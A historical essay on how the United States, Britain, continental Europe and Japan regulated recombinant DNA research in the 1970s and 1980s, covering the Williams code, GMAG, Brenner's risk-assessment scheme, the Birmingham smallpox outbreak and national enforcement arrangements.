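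Martin Cline's case was more serious. Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles, treated two young women for beta-thalassaemia, an inherited disease in which the body makes too little of one of the proteins in haemoglobin. In July 1980, he treated one in Jerusalem and the other in Naples. He removed some of their bone marrow, exposed the cells to recombinant DNA that included a working copy of the missing gene, and returned them to the patients. His university's committee on human subjects had not approved the experiment, and it turned down his application that month. The treatment apparently neither helped nor harmed the women.

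The *Los Angeles Times* broke the story in October. The NIH investigated and decided in 1981 that Cline had violated both the federal rules on human subjects and the recombinant DNA Guidelines. He stepped down as head of his division, lost some of his grants and had to accept closer supervision of later ones. The NIH could punish him for work he did in Israel and Italy, where its rules had no legal force, because he still needed its money at home. It had no such leverage over a company scientist in California or a foreign researcher funded by their own government.

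## Britain: a national committee and a safety law

British biologists read the same 1974 letter as the Americans, and several heard the same arguments at Asilomar, but their government endorsed a looser code instead of adopting the NIH Guidelines. It also appointed a national committee to judge experiments one at a time and used a workplace safety law to make both companies and universities report their recombinant DNA work.

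### The Ashby report

The Advisory Board for the Research Councils, which coordinated Britain's public research funders, set up a working party to assess the potential benefits and hazards of the new techniques. Cassata and de Chadarevian date it to 27 July 1974, within days of the Berg letter. Eric Ashby, a former vice-chancellor of Cambridge University, chaired it, and Sydney Brenner gave evidence. According to *Are null segregants new combinations of heritable material*, a paper on how governments regulate gene technology, Brenner recommended sorting experiments into categories, with stricter precautions where the possible harm was worse.

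Ashby's group published its report in January 1975, a month before Asilomar. The group argued that the moratorium should be "no more than a pause" and that work should continue under the precautions that medical laboratories already used for dangerous germs. It also recommended a biological safety officer in each laboratory, a central advisory service and a code of practice. It did not rank experiments by risk. Each safety officer was to decide what precautions an experiment needed, but the group did not discuss what qualifications the officers should have for this.

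Russell finds the report hasty. The group listed hazards and benefits and weighed them by intuition, and most of its expert witnesses were scientists who hoped to use the techniques. It thought precautions plainly unreasonable for most experiments on plants, overlooking the chance of creating a crop disease. It mentioned germ warfare but dropped the subject as outside its remit, although its remit was to assess hazards.

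In *Tailored genes*, the science journalist Bernard Dixon (1975) praised the proposed safeguards and the readable prose but could not understand why the group wanted work to go on while the safeguards were still being developed, with an international meeting on the question only weeks away. His objection was reasonable, because precautions against known germs depend on knowing what the germ does and how it spreads, and nobody knew that about the new organisms. The later scientific consensus was closer to Ashby's optimism than to Asilomar's caution, but nobody had the evidence for that optimism in January 1975.

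### The Williams code

On 6 August 1975 the education secretary, Fred Mulley, announced a second working party to write the code. He asked scientists not to start the more hazardous experiments until it had reported. Some scientists were already impatient. At a meeting of about a hundred scientists in Oxford that July, closed to the press, participants reportedly admitted that some people had begun work.

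Sir Robert Williams, director of the Public Health Laboratory Service, chaired the new group. He had served on Ashby's working party and on another, led by Godber, on known dangerous germs. His group consulted more widely than Ashby's had, taking evidence from trade unions, the employers' federation and government departments as well as scientists. Its report appeared in August 1976, two months after the NIH Guidelines.

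The Williams code had four categories of physical containment, and they did not line up exactly with the American P levels, which ran from an ordinary open laboratory (P1) to an isolated building (P4). Russell gives the comparison:

| Williams category | Nearest American level |
|---|---|
| No equivalent | P1 |
| I | Stricter than P2 |
| II | Roughly P3 |
| III | No equivalent; between P3 and P4 |
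| IV | P4 |

The group's code had no equivalent of the American EK scale for grading weakened host bacteria. Williams and his colleagues accepted that a safer host or purer DNA could justify moving an experiment to a lower category, but thought nobody could define the conditions without looking at the particular experiment. For the same reason, they assigned only a few sample experiments to categories, as a guide. Unlike the NIH, they banned nothing outright. A central committee would decide each case, and its decisions would build up into something like case law.

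### Who sat on GMAG

The committee was the Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group (GMAG). Mulley's successor, Shirley Williams, who was not related to Sir Robert, named its members in Parliament in December 1976. Its chairman, according to Hansard (1976), the official record of Parliament, was Sir Gordon Wolstenholme, director of the Ciba Foundation, a scientific charity. Of the nineteen members, eight were scientific or medical experts, four represented the public interest, four came from the trade unions and two from management. It was very unusual at the time for scientists to be in the minority on a body that reviewed scientific experiments. Shirley Williams later explained that few people did this work, and that a committee with too many of those people would in effect have regulated itself.

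The unions had lobbied for their seats. The Association of Scientific, Technical and Managerial Staffs, a white-collar union with members in laboratories, saw a chance to prevent accidents instead of going to court after them. Public representation was harder to put into practice, because nobody had elected the public members and the education department published no criteria for choosing them. After two years the department asked one of the four, Jerome Ravetz, to step down in the interests of "balance and continuity". Ravetz, a historian and philosopher of science at Leeds University, was an active member and sometimes critical of policy. Two of the other public members wanted to leave, so his removal left only one of the original four, which seems at odds with the aim of continuity.

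A laboratory that wanted to do an experiment sent GMAG a proposal. The group considered the experiment, the laboratory's facilities, and the training and experience of the scientists, technicians and safety officer, and then advised on a category. The same experiment could therefore fall into different categories at different laboratories. By mid-February 1978 GMAG had received 102 proposals from twenty-seven centres, some of them industrial. It had put thirty-one in Category I, forty in Category II, twenty-seven in Category III and four in Category IV. A part-time committee could manage this load of about seven proposals a month, and even GMAG's critics in industry acknowledged that it replied quickly.

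Russell credits GMAG's example with persuading the Americans to broaden the RAC, which later had to draw at least a fifth of its members from fields such as law, public health and public attitudes. Pressure in Congress probably mattered at least as much, but the American committee did move towards the British pattern.

### The duty to notify

Ashby's group had overlooked the Health and Safety at Work Act, which Parliament passed in 1974. Earlier safety laws mostly dealt with factories and left out millions of workers. The new Act gave every employer and self-employed person a general duty to protect workers and the public as far as was "reasonably practicable". Taylor explains in *Regulatory Oversight of the Use of Genetically Modified Organisms* that this phrase meant weighing cost, time and trouble against the size of the risk. The Act also set up a Health and Safety Commission to make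 policy and a Health and Safety Executive (HSE) with inspectors who could prosecute. Sir Robert Williams's group saw that ministers could use the Act to make laboratories report their experiments, without asking Parliament for a new law.

Publication of the Williams report was delayed three months while the Commission drafted the regulations. The draft required notice of any activity likely to alter "the genetic constitution of any organism", which, read strictly, covered making yoghurt, spraying roses and having children. It also proposed that laboratories report to the HSE, while GMAG only advised the inspectors. Scientists feared a legal bureaucracy and attacked both proposals. The Commission had to ask GMAG for a workable definition, and the regulations did not come into force until 1 August 1978, two years after the draft. Until then, notification was voluntary. According to Hansard's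 *Genetic engineering and manipulation*, Shirley Williams assured Parliament during this period that the Microbiological Research Establishment at Porton Down, a site known for germ warfare research, notified GMAG of all its genetic manipulation work.

From August 1978 anyone planning to make recombinant DNA, including drug companies, the self-employed and research students, had to notify both the HSE and GMAG. The regulations did not require a licence or oblige anyone to follow GMAG's advice. They also covered only the making of recombinant organisms, not their later use in a factory or release outdoors, a gap that remained until new regulations in 1989. GMAG expected the Act's general duties to cover manufacturers and suppliers in the meantime.

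Inspectors could still use GMAG's advice as the standard for judging whether a laboratory was meeting its general duties under the Act, and a court would probably have asked a laboratory that ignored the advice to explain why. Because of this, officials recommended that GMAG issue a disclaimer, in case the education secretary was held liable for bad advice. GMAG itself had been willing to accept legal responsibility for its advice.

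Inspectors had to visit a laboratory before any Category III or IV work could begin. But by January 1979 the HSE had only three specialist inspectors for the subject, and no fixed programme of return visits. A scientist with permission for a Category II experiment could have turned it into a Category III experiment without telling anyone. The HSE thought this unlikely, because inspectors could arrive unannounced and because scientists publish their work. Companies, however, often have good reasons not to publish.

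### How the British and American systems differed

American scientists could look up the requirements for an experiment in the Guidelines, whereas in Britain GMAG judged each experiment. The American requirements stayed the same until the NIH revised the whole document, while GMAG could take account of new evidence at its next meeting. However, British researchers could not be sure of their category until they asked. The NIH thought central review of every experiment would be too cumbersome in a country as large as the United States, and it was probably right. Foreign governments choosing a model could apply the American tables without much expertise of their own, but they needed a committee like GMAG to use the Williams code properly.

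The British rules covered everybody, including the companies that the NIH Guidelines did not reach. This was partly luck, because Britain had passed a general safety law in the year of the Berg letter, for reasons unrelated to gene-splicing. It could therefore extend the rules to industry by writing regulations, which attract much less attention than a bill. The United States needed a new law to close the same gap and never passed one.

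The two countries also relied on different kinds of containment. The Americans allowed simpler laboratories for experiments that used weakened bacteria. The British preferred to rely on laboratTories and working practices, because microbiologists had long experience of using them with dangerous germs, and they generally required a more secure laboratory for a given experiment. GMAG later compiled a list of approved weakened hosts and took them into account in its decisions. The European Science Foundation eventually recommended the British approach for Europe.

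### Brenner's three factors

Williams's code and the NIH Guidelines both ranked experiments largely by how closely the source of the DNA was related to humans. This was a rough substitute for the thing people actually worried about, which was whether an organism would hurt somebody. In November 1978 GMAG published a different method in *Nature* and invited comments. Brenner had devised it. He broke the accident into steps and asked how likely each one was:

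- **Access:** the chance that an escaped organism gets into a person's body and reaches tissue that it could affect.
- **Expression:** the chance that the foreign gene actually makes its protein.
- **Damage:** the chance that the protein harms the person.

Harm needs all three, so multiplying them gives a rough estimate of the overall risk. GMAG recognised that nobody could supply precise figures and asked local safety committees for "approximate orders of magnitude", which a technical panel would then check.

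Suppose two laboratories want to put the human insulin gene into *E. coli* K-12. One only wants enough copies of the gene to sequence it. The other wants the bacteria to make insulin and might use either the ordinary strain or a weakened one. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic and are not GMAG's.

| Experiment | Access | Expression | Damage | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene copied for sequencing, ordinary K-12 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 trillion |
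| Gene arranged to produce insulin, ordinary K-12 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Gene arranged to produce insulin, weakened K-12 | 1 in 1 million | 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 billion |

All three experiments use the same human DNA, so a ranking by source would put them at the same level. On these figures, the second is a million times riskier than the first, and using the weakened host cuts that difference by a factor of a thousand. In practice, the scheme lowered the containment required for academics who only wanted to study a gene. Companies gained less because they nearly always wanted the protein.

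The inputs were guesses. *Nature* reported on a trial in which people's estimates for the same experiments differed widely, but they ranked the experiments in much the same order. The table may explain why. If ordinary K-12 were really a hundred times better at getting into people than the figures assume, the first two results would both rise a hundredfold and the order of all three would stay the same. Agreement on the order was useful, but a committee still had to decide how much risk to accept when setting the boundary between Category II and Category III.

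The multiplication also works only if each figure is the chance of that step once the earlier ones have happened. A gene that helped bacteria settle in the gut and also harmed the gut would raise access and damage together, so estimating the two separately would understate the risk.

GMAG first ran the scheme alongside the old categories and then adopted it. According to Hansard (1980), the British guidelines in force in July 1980 dated from 1 January, and GMAG was already reviewing them again. British laboratories no longer use the method. The University of York's *Risk assessment & classification of GM activities* describes it as no longer sufficient. It essentially assessed whether a foreign gene would make a host strain more dangerous, and it often did not reliably indicate the right containment, especially once genetic modifications became more complex.

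### Commercial secrets

Bringing companies into the system meant asking them to describe valuable experiments to the outsiders on GMAG. Companies feared that this disclosure would count as publication and spoil a later patent application, and that some of the six management and union members might have links with rival firms. Members had signed the Official Secrets Act, but that was thought to protect government information and not a company's. The union members respected the need for confidentiality but refused any promise that might stop them from warning the people they represented.

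According to Hansard (1978), GMAG adopted a special procedure for sensitive proposals on 16 December 1977, for a trial period of six months. A company could ask the chairman to treat a proposal as confidential. Members with a conflict of interest then withdrew and received no details, and those who stayed had to sign a confidentiality declaration. GMAG also obtained an assurance that sending it a proposal would not count as prior disclosure under patent law. At first the procedure shut out the union members. Hansard's *Genetic manipulation* records that three of the four had signed the declaration by the meeting of 16 February and took part in discussing the confidential proposals.

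For a small number of proposals, GMAG asked some of its members to leave the room. A parliamentary select committee that studied the subject in 1978 and 1979 disliked this arrangement, which seemed to create "first and second class members". Shirley Williams replied that Britain had probably gone further than any other country in regulating private research in such a commercial field. Her claim was fair, but the members asked to leave were the ones who knew most about industry. The public could not check what the remaining members decided, because GMAG's meetings, unlike the RAC's, were closed.

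### Smallpox at Birmingham

In August 1978, the month the notification regulations took effect, smallpox escaped at Birmingham University and killed a photographer who worked there. Henry Bedson, the professor whose laboratory held the virus, killed himself. The accident had nothing to do with recombinant DNA, but it tested the kind of containment that British rules relied on most.

A separate committee, the Dangerous Pathogens Advisory Group, had vetted the laboratory. Its inspector visited in February 1976, when no smallpox work was under way. The laboratory had no air lock, shower, changing facilities or double-ended autoclave, but the inspector let this pass because Bedson had a reputation as an experienced and careful virologist. The inspector and Bedson spent most of the visit talking about smallpox research in general. Later the World Health Organization told Bedson that it would stop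 supporting his work after 1978, and he sped the work up to meet the deadline. The WHO's own inspectors criticised his safety procedures, but the WHO let the work continue. The public learned of the official report only when the scientific staff union published its copy.

Ashby's group had remarked in 1975, after an earlier smallpox outbreak in London, that the dramatic reaction to a failure of containment showed how rare such failures were. The Birmingham inquiry made that remark look complacent. It found that an inspector had judged the laboratory by the reputation of the man who ran it, and that the precautions that were supposed to apply did not exist.

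GMAG's system had some advantages that might have helped it catch the problems at Birmingham. HSE inspectors were not colleagues of the scientists they visited, and they interviewed safety committees and employees' representatives as well as the head of the laboratory. But they also visited before the work began and had no fixed date for returning, which was a large part of what went wrong at Birmingham. The law was also a weak deterrent, since the authorities had difficulty prosecuting the university. After the outbreak, the government put trade unionists on the Dangerous Pathogens Advisory Group, making it more like GMAG. The Godber working party had once thought that the advisory group might take over genetic manipulation too.

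### GMAG's replacement

GMAG survived the change of government in May 1979, although the new education secretary, Mark Carlisle, had said in opposition that he trusted experts and had doubts about wider representation on such bodies. Ministers opposed a draft European directive on recombinant DNA as too restrictive, according to Hansard (1980). The drug industry's association and the chemical company ICI had already asked for GMAG's technical work to move to a professional body under the HSE, which they were used to dealing with.

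In March 1983 Margaret Thatcher told Parliament that consultations on GMAG's future would begin shortly, and the government then decided to abolish it. The education minister Peter Brooke explained (Hansard, *Genetic manipulation advisory group*) that experts increasingly agreed that the hazards, "though real, are less than had been feared", and that the growth of large-scale industrial processes called for different advice. The members' terms ended on 29 February 1984, and an Advisory Committee on Genetic Manipulation took over under the Health and Safety Commission. Taylor, who was its secretary, describes a membership from "both sides of industry" plus scientific and medical experts, and does not mention separate seats for the public interest. The duty to notify stayed in force. The new committee's first chairman was Sir Robert Williams, whose working party had recommended creating GMAG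 eight years earlier.

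## Continental Europe: choosing between American and British rules

By the end of August 1976, continental governments could choose between the NIH Guidelines, which contained detailed tables, and the Williams code, which called for case-by-case review. Neither the American nor the British government could require anyone on the Continent to follow its code. Continental governments had to rely on advice, much of it from a small group of biologists who sat on several committees at once.

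### The EMBO committee

EMBO was a private association whose members chose one another, but governments paid for its fellowships and courses through the European Molecular Biology Conference (EMBC), which twelve countries had set up by treaty in 1969. EMBO's scientists therefore had regular access to government officials. On 3 July 1975 the members who had gone to Asilomar recommended to the EMBC that Europeans use the Asilomar statement and the Ashby report as interim rules. They also asked for a standing EMBO committee on recombinant DNA. The British delegates agreed on condition that the committee kept to technical questions and left regulation to governments, and the EMBC unanimously approved it.

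The committee started work in January 1976. All its members were scientists, including Weissmann, Philipson, Brenner and Ephraim Anderson, the bacteriologist who had complained about the tone of the Berg letter. John Tooze, EMBO's former executive secretary, recalls in an account EMBO later published that many of those involved wanted to do recombinant DNA experiments themselves. They knew the subject well and had a personal interest in how strict the rules would be.

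Tooze and Brenner had gone to La Jolla in December 1975 to watch the RAC vote on its draft. Tooze then sent a summary to the rest of the EMBO committee and pressed for an urgent meeting, because many of the smaller countries were waiting to hear whether the American rules would suit Europe. The committee met on 14 and 15 February 1976 at a hotel at Heathrow Airport.

In the minutes quoted by Cassata and de Chadarevian, Hans Zachau of the University of Munich argued that Europeans could not arrive at rules substantially different from the American ones, so they could only adopt those in principle and perhaps change how each country carried them out. The others agreed, and proposed the NIH rules for all of Western Europe except Britain, which was writing its own. They reasoned that everyone's estimates of the risk were largely conjecture, so a separate European code would have had no better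 foundation. The American draft was at least internally consistent. But the committee also described the NIH rules as "the upper limit of stringency necessary", meaning that countries could reasonably do less than the Americans but had no good reason to do more.

### The complaint about a veto

On 18 February, Weissmann sent the minutes to DeWitt Stetten, the RAC's chairman. He wrote that EMBO would consider any further tightening of the rules "unwarranted by the limited evidence that is at hand". The NIH had held its public hearing only the week before, and the RAC had not yet settled the points in dispute.

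In April the science journalist Nicholas Wade wrote that EMBO had a kind of "veto power" over the American draft. At hearings in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that summer, critics quoted his article at length as evidence that Europeans had influenced the American rules. Their suspicion was plausible because the NIH wanted other countries to accept its rules, and if it made them too strict, Europeans could ignore them and get ahead of American laboratories. Cassata and de Chadarevian conclude that EMBO used international competition as leverage over the final text.

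"Veto" was too strong a word, though, because the RAC and Fredrickson still made the draft stricter in several places after Weissmann's letter. EMBO may have discouraged them from going further.

### John Tooze's several posts

Tooze's positions show how the rules could cross the Atlantic without diplomats. As EMBO's executive secretary, he helped run its committee. He and Zachau also sat on the genetic manipulation working group of the European Science Foundation (ESF), an association of national research councils and academies. According to Russell, Tooze worked in the ESF's secretariat, joined the permanent committee that followed the working group, and wrote summaries of European controls for the RAC. He was also secretary of COGENE, the genetic experimentation committee of the International Council of Scientific Unions, a worldwide federation of scientific bodies.

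Other members had similar connections. Brenner and Anderson advised the World Health Organization, Ken Murray of Edinburgh belonged to COGENE, and many EMBO committee members sat on the national committees that were choosing their countries' rules. A national committee could learn from its own members what the Americans were planning, often before the NIH had published anything.

A government might hear the same view from EMBO, the ESF and COGENE and think it had three independent opinions, although Tooze had helped form all of them. He later used his positions in these organizations to press for looser rules. But he said in a March 1976 interview that it was "open to debate" whether the technical experts should be drawing up policy at all.

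Sharing members did not always lead to the same advice, however. In autumn 1976, the two European bodies disagreed.

### The ESF prefers the British code

Povl Riis of the University of Copenhagen chaired the ESF's working group of twenty-one biologists, physicists and lawyers. On 10 September 1976 the group discussed the NIH Guidelines and the Williams report, and recommended the British code for Europe. According to Russell, the group liked the code's wider coverage, its flexibility and its greater reliance on secure rooms. It also expected other European countries to have laws comparable to those that supported the code in Britain. The ESF's assembly adopted the recommendation in October.

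The expectation about laws was optimistic, since several continental countries had nothing that would fit as neatly.

EMBO's committee met again on 18 and 19 September at the request of the ESF and the EMBC governments to compare the two codes in detail. It had backed the American rules in February but now left the choice to each country. It advised every government to set up a national committee with the right to inspect laboratories, and warned against combining procedures from the two codes.

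The ESF gave the same warning, partly because a country that mixed the codes could end up with the less strict part of each. The NIH, for example, allowed biologists to clone random pieces of frog DNA in a fairly ordinary P2 laboratory, but only with a specially weakened EK2 host. A British committee might accept the usual K-12 strain but require a more secure laboratory. A country that took its laboratory rule from the Americans and its rule on bacteria from the British would allow the usual strain in a P2 laboratory, which neither the NIH nor the British committee would have accepted.

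EMBO's committee did not entirely follow its own advice. It recommended the lowest British category as the minimum laboratory standard everywhere, because the American P1 and P2 levels were laxer, and said nobody should do the experiments on the American banned list. These additions could only make a national code stricter, so they avoided the danger in the frog example.

The two bodies also competed to coordinate the national committees. Arthur Rörsch, the EMBC's secretary-general, proposed making EMBO's committee the top advisory body for recombinant DNA work in Western Europe. Britain objected because it preferred the ESF, and it described the EMBO committee as merely "the repository of scientific and technological wisdom" on the subject. The delegates put off a decision. In January 1977, the ESF created its own Liaison Committee for Recombinant DNA Research, with EMBO as its technical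 adviser.

The Liaison Committee first met in March 1977 and included representatives of the NIH and the Canadian Medical Research Council. It could not bind anyone, but its members included the research councils that ran most of the national committees. By 1980 the members preferred the revised American guidelines, but they decided not to recommend them because no single text would fit the politics of every member country. They thought every member country already had similar precautions in force or planned, and the ESF used this as an argument against a directive that the European Commission had drafted.

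### France: an agreement instead of a law

French scientists asked for controls themselves. In June 1974, before the Berg letter came out, the biologist Philippe Kourilsky applied for a grant for a project that included gene-splicing. The National Centre for Scientific Research, the main public research agency, awarded the grant after the letter appeared but advised him orally not to spend it on gene-splicing. Kourilsky then contacted the ten or so other French scientists likely to want to do such experiments. Together they wrote to the government's research office, the Délégation Générale à la Recherche Scientifique et Technique (DGRST), to ask for some form of control.

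Recombinant DNA work was unpopular at the Pasteur Institute in Paris. More than four hundred people came to Kourilsky's lecture there on Asilomar, about a hundred of them from outside the institute. In an unofficial vote, some 30 per cent of the molecular biology department opposed building a special room for the experiments. A wider poll that included technicians and junior scientists found 80 per cent against. The department's governing committee went ahead with the room anyway. People at the institute were also worried about its finances, so the 80 per cent figure probably reflects more than fear of the experiments.

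The DGRST signed an agreement with the major research institutions, which promised to submit all their staff's planned experiments to a central committee. The agreement in effect covered industry too, so the government saw no need for a law. In June 1975 it divided the task between two bodies. The Control Commission, made up of fourteen experts and four observers representing trade unions and technicians, met every month to decide what precautions each proposal needed. It considered about fifty proposals in its first two years. The Ethical Review Group was to examine the moral, legal and philosophical questions that the organisers of the Asilomar conference had left out.

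Few other countries had anything like the ethics group, whose members were eminent people Tooze called "mandarins". But the group had little to do, because it considered only cases referred by the technical experts on the Control Commission, who seldom referred any.

French laboratories worked first under the Asilomar statement and then under the NIH Guidelines. Kourilsky and a colleague, Giorgio Bernardi, meanwhile drafted a French code that drew on both the American and British ones. The government issued the draft in June 1977 and adopted the code in December. Its containment levels were close to those EMBO's committee was by then recommending, which were lower than the American ones.

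Philipson and Pierre Tiollais wanted to clone fragments of DNA from an adenovirus, a type of virus that commonly causes colds. American rules allowed this only in a P4 laboratory, the most secure kind, but the Control Commission and EMBO's committee both approved it at P3. Philipson had been on EMBO's committee from the start, so its review was hardly independent. The French sent their draft code to the NIH before its December 1977 hearings on revising the Guidelines, so the Americans knew that a foreign government was about to allow work they were still restricting.

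### West Germany: from guidelines to a law

After Asilomar, the German Research Association, which funds university research, set up a commission to write guidelines and advise on possible legislation. The commission included people from industry and the trade unions. While it worked, laboratories used the Asilomar statement and then the NIH rules. Russell reports that the commission had produced four drafts by March 1977. It finished in February 1978.

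West Germany's rules drew on both the American and British codes. Grant applicants had to describe their experiments, their laboratory and the training of their scientists and safety officers, and the commission supervised how they classified the work, much as GMAG did in Britain. The government also drafted a law and consulted the British about it. Scientists and EMBO's committee opposed the idea, and the division of powers between the federal government and the states complicated legislation. By the end of 1980 West Germany still had no law on recombinant DNA.

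Scientists lost that argument in the following decade. Genetic engineering became a major political issue, and a parliamentary commission wrote a report on its prospects and risks. According to The Scientist's *In West Germany, Biotechnology Faces Its Day Of Reckoning*, the commission recommended a total ban on releasing genetically altered microorganisms into the environment, and researchers feared that a law would force them to stop their experiments.

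Werner Franke, a cell biologist in Heidelberg who had become the EMBC's secretary-general, tried to use EMBO's old advisory role to influence the law. At his urging, the EMBO Council argued in an October 1988 statement that Europe should have one set of rules, based on what an organism could do, whatever technique had produced it. Franke resigned in November 1989, complaining that the research ministry had not even passed the statement to the relevant parliamentary committees. He compared the treatment of molecular biologists to Galileo's. A week later the German delegation apologised and blamed an office mistake, and he withdrew his resignation.

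The Bundestag, West Germany's parliament, passed a fairly strict Gene Technology Act in May 1990. Franke thought scientists had acted too late and that their voice "carried too little weight with legislators". I don't think lateness was the main problem. In the 1970s EMBO's members persuaded research councils and advisory committees on which they or their colleagues sat. They had no comparable position in the Bundestag, where Greens and Social Democrats disagreed with them about whether scientists should be in charge.

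### The Netherlands: political deadlock

The Dutch began much as everyone else did, with a temporary committee that the Royal Academy of Science set up after Asilomar. A permanent committee took over early in 1976. That April the Dutch became the first to ask EMBO's committee for formal advice on a particular experiment, which Richard Flavell had designed at the University of Amsterdam. Tooze told his colleagues that their credibility, at least in the Netherlands, would depend on how they replied.

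In March 1977 the Dutch committee recommended the British code with some American elements, so the advice against mixing had little effect. The committee also wanted at least one Category III laboratory, a separate committee on ethical and social questions, and a supervisory commission that would register experiments and could punish violations.

Trade unions and left-wing parties lobbied against the recommendations, and the government chose to ignore the proposals but did not ban the research. Officials asked for "the greatest possible restraint", which was defined only by a gentleman's agreement among scientists. Nearly all Dutch researchers who wanted to use the technique either worked in foreign laboratories or obtained recombinant DNA that someone else had isolated and purified abroad, so the policy moved much of any danger from the experiments to neighbouring countries.

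A change of government eased the pressure, at least for work at the two lowest levels of containment. *Dutch recombinant DNA guidelines to be relaxed* (Schurring, *Nature*, 1978) reported that looser rules were on the way. But in February 1980 EMBO's committee was still particularly worried about how strict the Dutch rules were, and Russell judges that they were probably the toughest in the world as late as 1981. By 1980 Dutch funders were enforcing American guidelines, with a Dutch inspection commission to monitor them.

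Russell counts seven Dutch laboratories doing this research in 1980, compared with eighteen in Switzerland, which had less than half the population. Switzerland's large drug companies probably account for some of the difference, so the figures can't show how much work the deadlock prevented.

### Denmark's early law

Denmark adopted the British guidelines and at first relied on researchers to submit proposals voluntarily. The research councils could withhold funds, and the labour inspectorate approved the laboratories. In early 1980 the councils were handing responsibility to the national health service. EMBO's committee advised against special legislation there too, but Denmark passed a Gene Technology Act in 1986, four years before West Germany did. Cassata and de Chadarevian describe it as very strict. It covered organisms based on the technique used to produce them, an approach the EMBO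 Council later argued against.

### Why the same text led to different practice

Each code depended on something its home country already had, the NIH's grants in one case and Britain's safety law in the other. A government could copy the containment levels in an afternoon, but it had to find its own way to make anyone follow them. Russell's survey of national systems shows how varied the results were:

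| Country | Rules in use by about 1980 | Main means of enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| France | Its own, drawing on both codes | Agreement between the state and research institutions |
| West Germany | Its own, drawing on both codes | Grant applications |
| Netherlands | American | Control of research funds |
| Denmark | British | Control of research funds; approval of laboratories |
| Sweden | American, after starting with the British | Legal duty to submit proposals |
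| Norway | American | Control of research funds; industry complied voluntarily |
| Switzerland | American | Voluntary register |
| Hungary | American | Law |

Five of these countries used American rules, which bound company scientists by law in Hungary but only by voluntary understanding in Norway. At a meeting in April 1977, Swiss biologists discussed making the guidelines binding. Some speakers wanted this, but the twenty-five cantons were responsible for public health, so a federal rule would have been difficult to write.

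The committees that applied the rules also differed. Sweden's eleven-person committee included members of parliament and trade unionists, while Switzerland's at first had only experts from science, government and industry. Norway's had six scientists, a lawyer and an artist. Many national committees reviewed individual proposals, as Britain's GMAG did, even where they used the American tables.

Timing also mattered, because the American text kept changing. Sweden had planned to use the British code together with the American list of banned experiments. By 1980 it had switched to the revised American guidelines, which were now looser than the British ones. It kept its British-style committee. A country that had adopted the 1976 text and not updated it would have been stricter than the United States while nominally following the same rules. Russell found that national rules tended to become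 more alike over time, but often only because the stricter countries relaxed theirs.

### The high-containment laboratory at Heidelberg

Some of the 1976 rules required laboratories that most European universities did not have. In their letter of June 1974, Weissmann and Philipson had suggested putting a laboratory for high-risk experiments in the European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL), a joint research centre that European governments were about to build in Heidelberg. John Kendrew, its first director-general, was unenthusiastic. He had spent more than ten years negotiating for a centre that would concentrate on the structure of molecules, and he told Weissmann that the new facilities would need extra money and distort EMBL's research plans. Weissmann complained that Europeans could not do important experiments because "a fairly small group of colleagues" had banned them.

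Several governments also wanted the facility, and Kendrew changed his mind. In July 1975 he proposed a separate hut of about 400 square metres, at a cost of about $690,000. Britain offered free use of its laboratories at Porton Down instead. The other delegations preferred Heidelberg. Kendrew recalled that most of them disliked the idea of starting the research behind the gates of a British defence establishment. By November the plan had grown to 700 square metres, including 200 for medium- and high-risk laboratories. It would cost about $2 million to build and $1 million a year to run. EMBL could pay for it within the budget governments had already approved.

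Builders finished the hut in November 1977, before EMBL itself officially opened. The centre then hired a safety officer, who visited containment laboratories abroad and wrote house rules. It also set up a safety committee, although German rules did not require one. P3 work began at the start of 1979, a few weeks after the NIH issued much looser guidelines.

The Germans had also relaxed their rules, and by November 1980 EMBL had received no requests to use the hut at P4. By then, many member countries had also built their own P3 laboratories. About three and a half years passed between Kendrew's first proposal and the first experiment, and in that time regulators decided that most of the work intended for the P4 rooms did not need them.

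The space was still useful because biologists wanted it for less hazardous work. By the end of 1979, recombinant DNA research had brought twelve postdoctoral fellows, four students and thirteen visitors to Heidelberg. In June 1981 Kendrew reported that the hut was probably the most crowded part of EMBL. The governing council kept some P4 capacity anyway, for countries that had no such laboratory or did not want one.

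## Japan and the wider spread

Japan had no equivalent of EMBO to keep its biologists in regular touch with the people writing the American and British codes, but it did have many laboratories. According to Russell, fifty laboratories in the United States were doing recombinant DNA research in 1980, compared with forty-five in Britain and thirty-five in Japan. Switzerland probably came next with eighteen, although the figure for West Germany was only a range of ten to twenty.

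### Japan writes its own rules

Biologists and critics in Japan wrote about the Berg letter in newspapers and journals, and Y. Tazima, who later described the debate, noticed hostility to the research among lay readers. The Genetics Society of Japan discussed the letter at its annual meeting on 9 September 1974. It then asked the Science Council of Japan, which represents the country's scientists, to study the matter, and the Council set up a Committee on Plasmid Research.

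After Asilomar, this committee recommended adopting safety standards based on the American and British ones and creating a steering committee to apply them. It recommended that no government agency fund any recombinant DNA research until the steering committee had ruled on its safety. It also wanted the government to build a high-containment laboratory and subsidise safety equipment, and it asked for a separate council of experts and non-experts to advise the steering committee.

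The Science Council responded by creating another committee, on science and society, and applied to gene-splicing three principles it already used for nuclear energy: independence, democracy and openness to public scrutiny. Russell thinks Japan was probably unique in deliberately putting the subject in this wider setting, but the French government had given its Ethical Review Group a similar task in 1975. The Japanese officially discussed the questions that Berg had kept off the agenda at Asilomar.

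Eight government ministries then formed a study group to write guidelines, with particular emphasis on including industry. Japan sent large groups abroad to examine other countries' controls. By 1980 its steering committee and advisory group had twenty-seven members in total. Fourteen were scientists, half of whom worked with recombinant DNA. The others were two lawyers, three representatives of the public, and specialists in medicine, biohazards and containment.

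Nagai, Nukaga and colleagues (2009), in *Self-regulation of recombinant DNA technology in Japan in the 1970s*, describe Japan's approach as self-regulation developed by the Science Council, the Ministry of Education and the Science and Technology Agency. They credit groups of molecular biologists and geneticists with a key role alongside officials.

Japan issued two sets of guidelines in 1979. The Ministry of Education wrote one for universities and its own research institutes, and the Science and Technology Agency wrote the other for everyone else. The agency's guidelines were probably dated 27 August 1979. In 1987 the Commission of the European Communities published a translation of Japanese guidelines with that date and the same title, *Guidelines for recombinant DNA experiments*.

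### How the Japanese rules compared with the American ones

The US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress, compared the rules of six countries in *Health, Safety, and Environmental Regulation*, a chapter of its 1984 report on commercial biotechnology. Much of the Japanese system resembled the NIH guidelines. It had four levels of laboratory, similar to P1 to P4, and two levels of weakened host. It treated DNA as more dangerous the closer its source was to humans, and it made some allowance for purified DNA. The head of each institution approved experiments after consulting a safety committee, and a safety officer monitored the work.

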